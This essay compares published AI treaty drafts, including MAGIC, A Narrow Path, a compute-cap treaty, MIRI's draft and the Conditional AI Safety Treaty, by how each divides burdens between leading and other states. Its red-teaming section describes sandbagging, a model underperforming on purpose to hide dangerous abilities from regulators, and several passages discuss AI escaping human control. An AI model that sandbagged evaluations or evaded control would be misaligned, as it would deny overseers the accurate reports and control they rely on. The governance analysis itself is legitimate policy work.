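# How published AI treaty drafts divide the burden between leading states and the rest

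## The drafts and how to measure who bears the burden

An AI treaty draft is a proposed text or outline for an agreement among states to limit the development of the most powerful AI. Researchers and campaign groups have published several since 2023, mostly because they fear that a future system could escape human control and, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. Such an agreement would affect countries differently. The leading states are the United States and China, where companies develop most frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The other states are all remaining countries, including some that make AI chips or chip-making machines but train no frontier models. Whether either group would sign depends a good deal on how a draft divides the burden between them.

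### The drafts and their authors

The earliest of the five drafts considered here dates from October 2023, when Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all kinds of mental work. MAGIC would be an international laboratory, the only one in the world permitted to build advanced AI. A month later, Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty for a global compute cap, a ceiling on the computation anyone may use to train a model. According to the survey *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), their draft set the ceiling very low, at 10^21 operations, and would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it.

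In October 2024, Miotti also published *A Narrow Path*, the plan of the campaign group ControlAI, with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. It begins with national laws meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) for 20 years, then adds international institutions.

The survey by Scholefield and colleagues ends with its own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025. Developers using more than a set amount of computation would face audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks proved unacceptable. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, though some now have other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The idea first appeared in *Time* the year before, according to Otto's post announcing the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*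 (2025).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, followed in November 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft has fifteen articles, plus commentary and precedents, and proposes a halt led by the United States and China. A much shorter version, MIRI's *Summary*, came out in May 2026.

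No government wrote any of these texts, and none is negotiating one. Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They offer their text as an end goal, with a series of smaller steps leading up to it.

### What governments have put forward

The official proposals are much less detailed. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop it within a year and to put independent oversight in place. The UN's own news service, whose account appears on allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quotes a softer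 request, that states "begin discussions" on a framework. Guterres's list of contents includes common approaches to testing and basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not manage these things alone. It does not include a limit on training or mention chips. He repeated the appeal to the Security Council the next day, this time referring to common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to hold states to the deadline.

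Two weeks before Bridgetown, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down their own models. They also promise to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". By 10 November, nine heads of state or government had signed, from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies had also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

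Neither the United States nor China was on that list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions. It also reports the French safety group CeSIA's view that the declaration lacks teeth. At Bridgetown, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they get access to markets.

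In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone somewhat further, calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The same month, President Trump brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), dealt mainly with self-regulation. So nothing governments have signed so far would make the United States or China stop a training run, and only the drafts describe how such a duty might work.

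### How to count training and chips

Most of the drafts draw their lines in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps. A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, nudges the weights so that the next prediction comes out slightly better, and does this over and over. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about

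6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

A training limit is a number of FLOP above which an agreement bans, licenses or monitors a training run. Drafters like this measure because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because computation needs chips, which are physical objects that come from a concentrated supply chain and can be found and counted by outsiders. The link between computation and capability is an observed pattern and could weaken. Scholefield and colleagues therefore describe a limit as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and report that most proposals expect to revise the number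 as training methods improve.

After the main training run, developers train the model further, for example on samples of good answers or by rewarding it for solving problems. This stage is called post-training. Running the finished model, called inference, also uses computation but doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers disagree about whether a limit on computation should count the main run alone or post-training and inference too. MIRI's draft has a separate, lower limit for post-training of 10^23 FLOP, compared with 10^24 for training in general. The choice affects how the burden is divided, because a rule that covers only training allows every finished model to stay in use.

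Chips can be counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip with, by MIRI's estimate, three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a reasonable guess is that it achieves half that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would complete a 10^22 run in about two weeks but take four years to complete a 10^24 run. A thousand would complete the 10^24 run in a little over three weeks, so anyone who wants to enforce a training limit has to know where the chips are.

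### The charge that limits lock in the leaders

In late 2026 American companies make the strongest models, the best Chinese ones trail by some months, and everyone else is further behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, whereas a joint pause with China would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July that computing power is also concentrated in a handful of companies and countries, according to IANS's *UN Chief* (2026).

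Because AI capabilities are so uneven across states, any limit on AI can be criticised for entrenching the leaders' advantage. On this view, a state that already has powerful models loses little if everyone agrees to build no more of them, while a state that hoped to develop its own loses the chance. States have raised the same complaint in nuclear diplomacy for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which MIRI used as the model for its draft's opening article, recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires all other members to commit not to acquire nuclear weapons.

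Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and that small states often get no chance to share their view of the rules that affect them. This comes close to the charge, but she was talking about AI rules in general and did not mention any of the drafts. Her complaint does apply to some treaty language. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would let only states that join it own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.

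The usual answer is to bind the leaders first. If the limit is well below what they already do, they have to stop at once, while a follower may still have room to grow. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their own plan, which is some evidence that the plan isn't meant to protect that lead. They refuse to exempt followers because, if superintelligence is as dangerous as they think, a halt that covers only the leaders would let whoever is next continue the race to build it.

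Suppose, for example, that an agreement bans all training above 10^24 FLOP. State A's largest runs use 10^26 FLOP and state B's use 10^22.

A has to cut its largest runs to a hundredth of their size and abandon any plans for larger ones. B doesn't have to change anything. It can grow its runs a hundredfold before reaching the limit, which would take a little over three years if it quadrupled them every year. If the limit were 10^21, as Miotti and Wasil wanted, B would also have to cut its runs, by a factor of 10, while A would have to cut by a factor of 100,000. At either level, the rule burdens A far more than B if we measure from where each state stands today.

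Despite this arithmetic, the agreement could still entrench A's lead, because A has the model it trained at 10^26 FLOP. If the agreement covers only training, A may keep running that model, while B may never train one as large. B could still catch up through better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's 10^26 model after a little more than four years, without breaking any rule. However, MIRI's draft also restricts the research behind such improvements, since the same progress would let anyone creep towards superintelligence under the limit. Whether a cap freezes the ranking of states thus depends less on the cap's level than on the rules around it, especially those on research and access to existing models.

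### Five measures of the burden

Burden, then, means what an agreement makes a state stop, declare, open to inspectors, pay, or leave to others to decide, measured from where that state stands today. For comparing the drafts it breaks down into five questions:

1. What must the state stop? Training runs come first, but a draft may also reach post-training and research.
2. What must it do with its chips? It might have to register them, move them to monitored sites, switch them off or destroy them. Any required reduction in what a state already has is a drawdown, which costs more than a promise not to expand.
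3. Whom must it let in? Inspectors may come from an international body or from a rival government, and may be on site permanently or arrive for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site suspected of a violation.
4. What say does it have over the rules? A state with a veto can block a tighter limit, while a state without one may have to live with whatever others decide.
5. What does it get in return? Drafts may offer access to AI systems, a share of the benefits or some form of security.

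Measuring from today favours the drafters' side of the argument over Mottley's, because it counts a halted training run in full but hardly counts an ambition that a state has not yet acted on. The fourth and fifth questions partly correct for this, since a follower that gives up a future option can at least ask for a vote or compensation.

The answers can also differ for the same state, most clearly for the chip-making countries. Most AI chips, MIRI notes, are Nvidia designs that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates on machines made only by the Dutch firm ASML. A training limit alone would require almost nothing of Taiwan or the Netherlands, but controls on chip production would put inspectors into their most valuable factories.

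## One shared laboratory and a ban for everyone else: MAGIC and A Narrow Path

Andrea Miotti helped write both MAGIC and *A Narrow Path*, which propose the same basic arrangement. Every state, including the United States and China, stops its companies from building the most powerful AI, while one laboratory that belongs to all the members continues the research.

### The case for a joint laboratory

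Developers don't understand the inner workings of the models they train. As Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis point out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), some abilities are discovered only after millions of people have started using a model. An audit of the finished model could therefore come too late, especially if its abilities grew quickly during training. Governments can regulate biological weapons without first engineering one, and Hausenloy and colleagues want AI systems to be controlled before they are built too. They also want the means to abort a training run at the first sign of danger.

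Competition discourages that kind of caution. Connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computation makes it more capable and easier to sell, whereas safer designs carry a "safety tax" in time or performance. Developers who accept the tax fall behind those who don't, so each has a reason to skip it, and a government that cares about its national lead has a reason to let them. The way out is for everyone to stop at once. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that this is in each country's national interest, because no country gains if anyone, itself included, builds a technology that could overpower the security forces of every government.

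Both plans include a shared laboratory because a ban alone would leave nobody working on how to control advanced AI, and both plans aim for its eventual benefits, which in *A Narrow Path* include an end to extreme poverty and almost limitless energy. The laboratory can go slowly because its monopoly leaves it without rivals, and shared ownership prevents any single government from having sole control of the result. *A Narrow Path* calls for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed", and in doing so also warns against a world where whoever wins the race dictates the terms.

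This argument is quite strong about racing but less convincing about pressure in general, since governments that had closed down part of their own industry would probably want something from the laboratory in return fairly soon.

### How MAGIC would work

MAGIC starts with a worldwide moratorium. Member states would forbid any training run above a set size (Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP) and order cloud companies to refuse such jobs. In 2023 almost all AI companies worked with a cloud provider, and the providers already tracked the size of training runs as part of their business, so the ban seemed to need no new monitoring inside each country. This approach wouldn't work for a company that owns its data centres, because no outside provider could refuse its jobs. Somewhat smaller runs would stay legal under national oversight, with reporting and regular audits. Members would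 verify one another's enforcement and eventually withhold AI chips from states that stayed out or broke the rules.

Only MAGIC could train models above the computation limit. This exclusivity is the first of the laboratory's four properties in the proposal, and it depends on computation remaining a decent guide to what a model can do. If smaller and cheaper models became dangerous, Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit, and the ban would then reach developers who were initially far below it.

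The laboratory would also focus on safety. MAGIC would begin by experimenting with the largest models of the day, then GPT-4 and its peers. Its researchers would next try to match those abilities with designs that people can understand and whose limits they can predict. One candidate imitates the steps of human reasoning, and another separates a system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. If the researchers could prove such a system safe, they would slowly make it more capable; otherwise, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the safer designs have little empirical evidence behind them so far, so the wait might be long.

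The plan for MAGIC includes strict security. Its machines would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. The site would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which gets on with both the United States and China. Hausenloy and colleagues also want MAGIC to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states, because some could be dangerous if stolen. For example, if MAGIC found a way to get today's abilities out of a much smaller model, anyone who stole the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable.

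Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from the public for years. But Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project, and MAGIC would deliberately recruit from rival states. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a single secretive laboratory may innovate slowly. As a fallback, they mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would add variety but also create more places where secrets could leak.

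The last property is collective support. The United States and China might launch MAGIC with a small coalition, but they would need to promise early and credibly that every other state could join. For security, the plan favours broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the research. Researchers would be selected by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, nationality. States left outside the laboratory would still get a share of its results. But selecting by expertise would favour researchers from the leading states, so a country without a frontier company might enforce the ban for years and never send anyone to the laboratory.

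*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), published in the same month, also gave MAGIC an emergency role. MAGIC would maintain a "kill switch", a system for detecting danger, alerting officials and then halting a training run or withdrawing a model already in use. Regulators would hold regular drills to find out how long this takes. For a leading state, withdrawing a model is more intrusive than halting a training run, because it affects products that its companies have already sold.

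Hausenloy and colleagues chose not to discuss whether any of this is politically feasible, or what laws would enforce the ban. They offer "one positive vision of the future" and briefly speculate that the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development could impose moratoria at home, with the treaty and MAGIC to follow. This puts the whole early burden on the leading states. They also don't say what would happen once a Chinese company caught up, which MIRI later estimated would take about six months, though an American president would presumably ask that first.

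The precedents don't solve this problem. When states phased out ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers could switch to a substitute, but MAGIC would have to invent one.

### The three phases of A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* places the ban before the laboratory. Phase 0, called Safety, is meant to secure 20 years without superintelligence. It consists of laws and institutions that countries should introduce immediately, linked by a treaty.

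ControlAI's brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes the national part in more detail. Each country would turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for a very large run, and would have to explain beforehand how it would shut down a system that proved too risky. Cloud companies and data centres above a certain capacity would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know their customers. Anyone who builds applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically unless their changes made the model significantly more capable.

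Four prohibitions would apply to models of any size:

- No AI may surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument for why it won't use its dangerous capabilities.
- No AI may be able to escape its designated environment. Even authorised access to outside networks is illegal if the regulator finds it unsafe by design.
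- No AI may improve or develop other AI systems.

A developer that broke one of these rules could lose its licences and face criminal charges, and the regulator could delete its AI systems. The full plan would also let a regulator dissolve the company and auction off its assets in extreme cases.

All of this would bind a country before it had any assurance from its rivals. The duties are formally the same everywhere, but a training licence restricts nobody in a country where no one trains frontier models. So the leading states would have to stop or license their most valuable companies, while most other states would mainly have to set up an office. The compute licence spreads the burden a little, since its threshold of 10^17 operations a second is equivalent to only about a hundred H100 chips, and many data centres outside the United States and China exceed that.

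Readers objected to the ban on AIs improving AIs as soon as the plan came out. One argued that it covers few dangers that the other rules miss, and that governments would find it either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. Someone replied on behalf of *A Narrow Path* that the rule applies only to "found systems", AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. Another reader pointed out that this definition seems to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. It would certainly include the models that a frontier company uses to write and test the code for its next model, so the leaders would lose a research method as well as their largest training runs.

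There is a reason to want such a rule, given the 20-year goal. If the computation needed for a given level of ability went on falling threefold each year, it would fall over 20 years by a factor of

3^20 ≈ 3.5 billion,

and no training limit could plausibly drop by that much. The trend may well not last so long. Still, a plan that promises two decades has to slow down research into better methods, and another reader of *A Narrow Path* considered this its main weakness, because watching large data centres does little to stop someone from finding a better algorithm.

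Phase 1, called Stability, adds international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue project. One of them is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, a joint project on keeping advanced AI under human control. A board of major states, modeled on the UN Security Council, would make the main decisions. One reader likened this to a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with competitors banned and more thought given to long-term stability. Another suggestion was that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, as companies do, to win over the industry. That would bring back some of the commercial pressure that a joint laboratory is meant to remove.

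In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would develop a science of intelligence, including reliable ways to measure it, and engineering methods that make AI safe by design. Transformative AI would be built using that science and those methods.

GUARD's exemption looks narrower than MAGIC's. MAGIC opens when the moratorium begins and may develop models more advanced than existing ones once it has proof of safety. GUARD is created after the national bans, and if Phase 0 prevents anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, GUARD has to wait as well.

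*The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024) collects audience questions from a webinar on the plan, including whether one or two states might permanently entrench their power while the world was still working on Phase 0. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of One World Trust, answered that work on Phase 1 could start earlier, but that halting the move towards AGI had to come first. He favoured two treaties, a quick one that leaves the great powers their vetoes and a more robust one for the long term. For other states, this sequence means accepting the leaders' privileges now in the hope of a fairer arrangement later.

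### What a leading state would give up

The most obvious loss is the right to have the best AI in the world. Both designs would end national work on frontier AI, which only the United States and China do much of. They leave alone narrow systems for tasks such as reading medical scans or spotting fraud, which make up most of the AI that most countries develop. The United States would lose more than China, because it would give up first place for the same share in the only laboratory allowed to continue. Some in Beijing might even see exchanging second place for that share as a gain.

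The leading states would also lose researchers, though this loss is less visible. MAGIC would recruit the world's leading AI researchers, many of whom work for companies in those states. They would join voluntarily, for money, reputation and the use of machines that would be illegal elsewhere. Many might not need persuading, since the moratorium would end much of their current work. They would be hard to get back, because MAGIC's contracts would bar them from similar AI projects after they left.

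Anyone with enough chips could copy and run the model weights. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to begin with the largest current models but do not say how it would get them. Companies might have to hand over or sell their weights, or MAGIC might train equivalents from scratch. Hausenloy and colleagues also do not say whether a company could keep running a model it had trained before the ban. They call for "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else" without defining it. They set out no formula for who pays for the laboratory and no compensation for the companies. The summary of *A Narrow Path* also does not specify whether GUARD would receive anyone's staff or weights.

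Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is much harsher here. Members would have to prohibit the development, possession and use of all systems above 10^24 FLOP, civilian or military, with no exception for existing models. Read literally, the treaty would require leading states to switch off models that their companies sell today, while followers that had never trained such models would lose only access to them. The survey by Scholefield and colleagues gives the ceiling as 10^21 FLOP, but that is the level at which regulation begins. A state whose largest runs use 10^22 FLOP would have to regulate them but could continue them.

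Recent American policy suggests that a handover is unlikely. In 2026, as Miotti recounts, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and later released a scaled-back version called Fable 5. The Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, which forced Anthropic to disable them. A government that bars foreigners from using a model would probably not send the weights to a laboratory in Singapore with Chinese staff.

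### The dispute over the exemption

Critics of MAGIC's exemption question why a system too dangerous for the United States to build would be safe for a consortium to build. If the training limit is so low that exceeding it is harmless, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects and will have a fair argument for doing so. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure what lies beyond it, MAGIC can't be sure either, and an AI that escapes human control is just as dangerous if it was built in an international laboratory. Guards and isolated networks might not contain it. The critics add that people may accept a rule with no exceptions because the alternative is death, but that an exception for "responsible" people encourages every government to claim that it qualifies.

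Hausenloy and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. Their closest reply is the set of conditions they place on MAGIC's work. MAGIC would first try to make safe versions of existing AI abilities, and would stop if it couldn't. Miotti and Wasil add that it could develop more powerful AI only once its researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could do so safely. Their treaty text provides for an international agency that studies powerful AI and could lift the moratorium based on similar evidence, but it names no exempt laboratory.

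This does get MAGIC past the first half of the dilemma. Some models are above the limit but familiar, because the public has already used them for some time, as it had used GPT-4 by late 2023. A laboratory that stays at the level of these models adds little new danger, and a single shared laboratory has no competitor pushing it further. National laboratories with the same permission would be under pressure from each other.

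The second half is harder because MAGIC is eventually supposed to develop more advanced AI, and it would need a test for whether that is safe. Miotti and Wasil reject the voluntary safety policies of AI companies partly because nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or reliable ways to detect them. An international laboratory would start with the same problem. It would have more time, though, and it would need evidence of safety before continuing, whereas a company may continue until someone shows danger. If that evidence never came, MAGIC would amount to a permanent ban plus a research institute, and the critics would have little left to object to. The risk is that the evidence is weak but everyone wants to believe it, because Miotti and Wasil leave the judgement to the laboratory's researchers and world leaders, who by then would have waited years for results.

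The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, handles the objection more neatly. It would allow very high-risk AI only inside a joint international laboratory, and ban AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity for everyone, including the laboratory, until adequate safety measures exist. The consortium would then have no special right to risk human survival. Someone would still have to distinguish "very high" from "extreme" risk before building the system, which raises the same measurement problem at a different point.

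Miotti's emphasis seems to have shifted. In the 2026 article, the United States bans superintelligence at home and then works with other countries towards an international prohibition. The article does not mention a joint laboratory. This avoids the dilemma, but it also removes the one thing MAGIC offered a leading state in exchange for giving up its lead.

### What the red-teaming found

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, a group that organises AI safety research events, held a red-teaming sprint to look for ways *A Narrow Path* could fail. Participants worked quickly, so their entries are more useful for identifying weaknesses than for judging how likely each one is to cause the plan to fail.

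The reviewer of one entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (Giftson T, 2025), picked out two of the problems it raised. The first is sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test, which could hide a model's dangerous abilities from a regulator. The second is that Phase 0 gives states little incentive to join the treaty. A government that already fears extinction needs no other incentive, but for any other government, Phase 0 is almost entirely a burden, because the institutions that might benefit it come in Phase 1.

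Another participant considered how the plan would fare in China, starting with the regulator. *A Narrow Path* asks for regulators that are adequately independent of political decision-making and can shut down projects and prosecute the people behind them. Chinese regulators answer to a political system in which the central government, local officials and well-connected companies can all pressure them. The failure might be gradual, through underreported training runs and lenient tests, until a company was well on its way to superintelligence and the regulator was either unaware or complicit.

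Local government is a second weak point. Under China's 2013–2017 air pollution plan, officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories, and this changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. A province with a celebrated AI company has similar reasons to protect it. The company could also cheat on its own, for example by training several smaller models below the limit and merging them afterwards.

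The participant proposed asking for competence and outside verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear regulators sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party, but they work with international inspectors and have a good record. Tighter central control might also make the provinces comply. It wouldn't help if the central government itself decided to break the treaty, and no domestic regulator could stop it.

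These doubts apply to the United States too. The participant thought that the United States and its leading companies might currently be the bigger obstacle to any agreement, and an American regulator with the power to dissolve a frontier company would also face political pressure. Independence is a weak guarantee between rivals, because neither government has much reason to trust an agency that the other appoints and pays.

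In the entry, the participant worried most that the reasons to comply could fade. China still struggles to make the most advanced chips in quantity, so it would suffer if other countries cut it off. As its own factories improve, it will have less to lose by leaving the treaty. *A Narrow Path* addresses states that defect, but only in Phase 1, and the participant wanted inducements offered from the beginning: access to advanced chips with built-in safety controls, senior roles in GUARD, and exclusive use of the best tested models. These offers would probably matter more to Beijing than to Washington, which already has the chips and the models and would mainly want proof that China had stopped.

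## A pause only when testers find unacceptable risk: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let developers train models of any size unless public testers find the risk unacceptable. MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* would both stop frontier companies first and call for evidence of safety later.

### The case for waiting

In a 2024 article, Barten argued that governments should agree in advance on what would make them stop AI development. Many people find a worldwide halt politically unpalatable, because AGI may be a long way off and AI can do a lot of good before then. But another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might put AGI within a few months' training, and governments are unlikely to negotiate a treaty that fast. Barten borrowed the idea from the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton,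 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended, which take effect only if a model turns out to have certain dangerous abilities.

Because the treaty requires a pause only if testers find unacceptable risk, a government can sign it without deciding who is right about the danger. If the feared abilities never appear, the treaty requires little more of that government than some audits. One early reader compared the plan to driving up to a cliff edge and trusting everyone to brake in time.

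Whether a pause would come in time depends on how early the tests detect danger, and Scholefield and colleagues, like Miotti and Wasil, have little trust in today's evaluations. Rewording a prompt can change a result significantly, and the UK AI Safety Institute has warned that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A dangerous model could therefore pass because the testers asked the wrong questions.

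Scholefield and colleagues don't expect governments to sign soon. They think people may respond only once AI has caused concrete harm, so they want to require companies to report incidents. They also think states could introduce some parts of the treaty right away, such as security audits and a duty on cloud companies to check who their customers are.

### What developers would have to do

The institutes would first set the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it, including whether post-training and inference count. They could add other measures if compute proved a poor guide. Other drafts suggest figures from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, but Scholefield and colleagues leave the number open. A developer that stays below the threshold would face no audits.

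Above the threshold, an AI safety institute or another public body would examine the model at intervals during its development. This would include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour as an attacker would. They would have much deeper access than a customer, who can only type in questions and read the answers. Full "white-box" access includes the weights, the activity inside the model, and permission to train it further. Testers who only saw a model refuse to help with a cyberattack would miss that it might comply after a little retraining, which anyone who stole the weights could do.

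Governments could more easily leave the other audits to accredited private firms, because these audits are less likely than a model audit to expose secrets. A security audit checks how well a developer protects its code, weights and training data. A governance audit covers risk assessments, emergency plans and whether staff take safety seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing employees.

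The treaty would "ideally" apply to military models as well as civilian ones. Otherwise, a leading state could move its riskiest work into a defence programme. Including military models would require defence ministries to show them to testers, though probably only to testers from their own country. The treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory, so it avoids the dispute over MAGIC's special status.

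Scholefield and colleagues give two accounts of who stops a dangerous model. Their abstract gives an international network of institutes the authority to pause development. In the detailed provisions, the institutes judge the risk, and member states are responsible for making the developer pause. Under the second, more specific version, nobody could order a company to stop if its own government refused.

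### How much risk is unacceptable

The trigger also leaves a gap when the institutes can't tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, which may happen often because evaluations are immature. Under the provisions, the institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose such a risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause begins only if they "determine" that it does, which shifts the burden to the testers.

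Scholefield and colleagues review two approaches, requiring proof that a model is dangerous and requiring proof that it is safe, but do not firmly choose one. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger and wants tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe. The treaty would let institutes demand a safety case with quantified risks, but would not require them to demand one.

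The paper also doesn't set a maximum risk. Barten's 2024 article suggested letting a developer go ahead if it showed that its model had less than, for example, a 0.002% chance a year of escaping human control. He described this as the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. The paper itself cites a looser American goal for reactors of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, or 0.01% a year.

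A limit of 0.002% is one in 50,000, which sounds strict. But it applies to each model. If thirty models each carried exactly that risk, independently of one another, the total would be

30 × 0.002% = 0.06% a year,

or about 1.2% over twenty years. That is a lot for an event that Barten thinks could cause human extinction, and damage to a reactor core is a far smaller disaster.

Showing that a model meets the limit would also be very hard. Demonstrating a risk below one in 50,000 from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 150,000 model-years without a failure, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers can't do the same for a model whose inner workings they don't understand. In practice the figure would probably come from expert judgement, and experts disagree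 enormously about this risk.

### Who bears the burden

The most demanding duties would apply only where companies train models above the threshold. If the threshold is fairly high, that mostly means the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty can be effective only if both countries take part. Most other states would have to report on cloud computing and help track chips. They would also need access to a testing body, and those without the money or expertise for their own could share a regional one.

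Even for the leading states, the burden may be light. They would have to open their companies' models to testers from the first day, but would have to pause only after a finding of unacceptable risk. That finding might come from a leading state's own institute. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, because these tests require security clearances and deep access. The institutes would therefore probably have to recognise each other's results, with an American body testing American models, a Chinese body testing Chinese ones, and all other states accepting what they reported.

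If the institutes applied the trigger strictly, an American company would probably reach a forbidden ability first and have to pause, while its Chinese rival could continue until it caught up. MAGIC would stop both on the same day, so a strict version of the "lighter" treaty might be harder for Washington to accept than it first appears. Washington would also have a reason to prefer a lenient institute.

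### What the institutes can do in 2026

The American institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the Commerce Department, is poorly equipped for this role. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could lead officials to alter or mute its findings, though others think it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

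CAISI can evaluate models before release under agreements with frontier developers, according to its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But these agreements do not give it a veto, and federal policy has moved away from creating one. In June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of work on the secure deployment of frontier models, and has them consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

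The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). When the White House unveiled its September accord with AI companies, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with them rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A treaty that obliged Washington to pause a company's model would reverse this policy.

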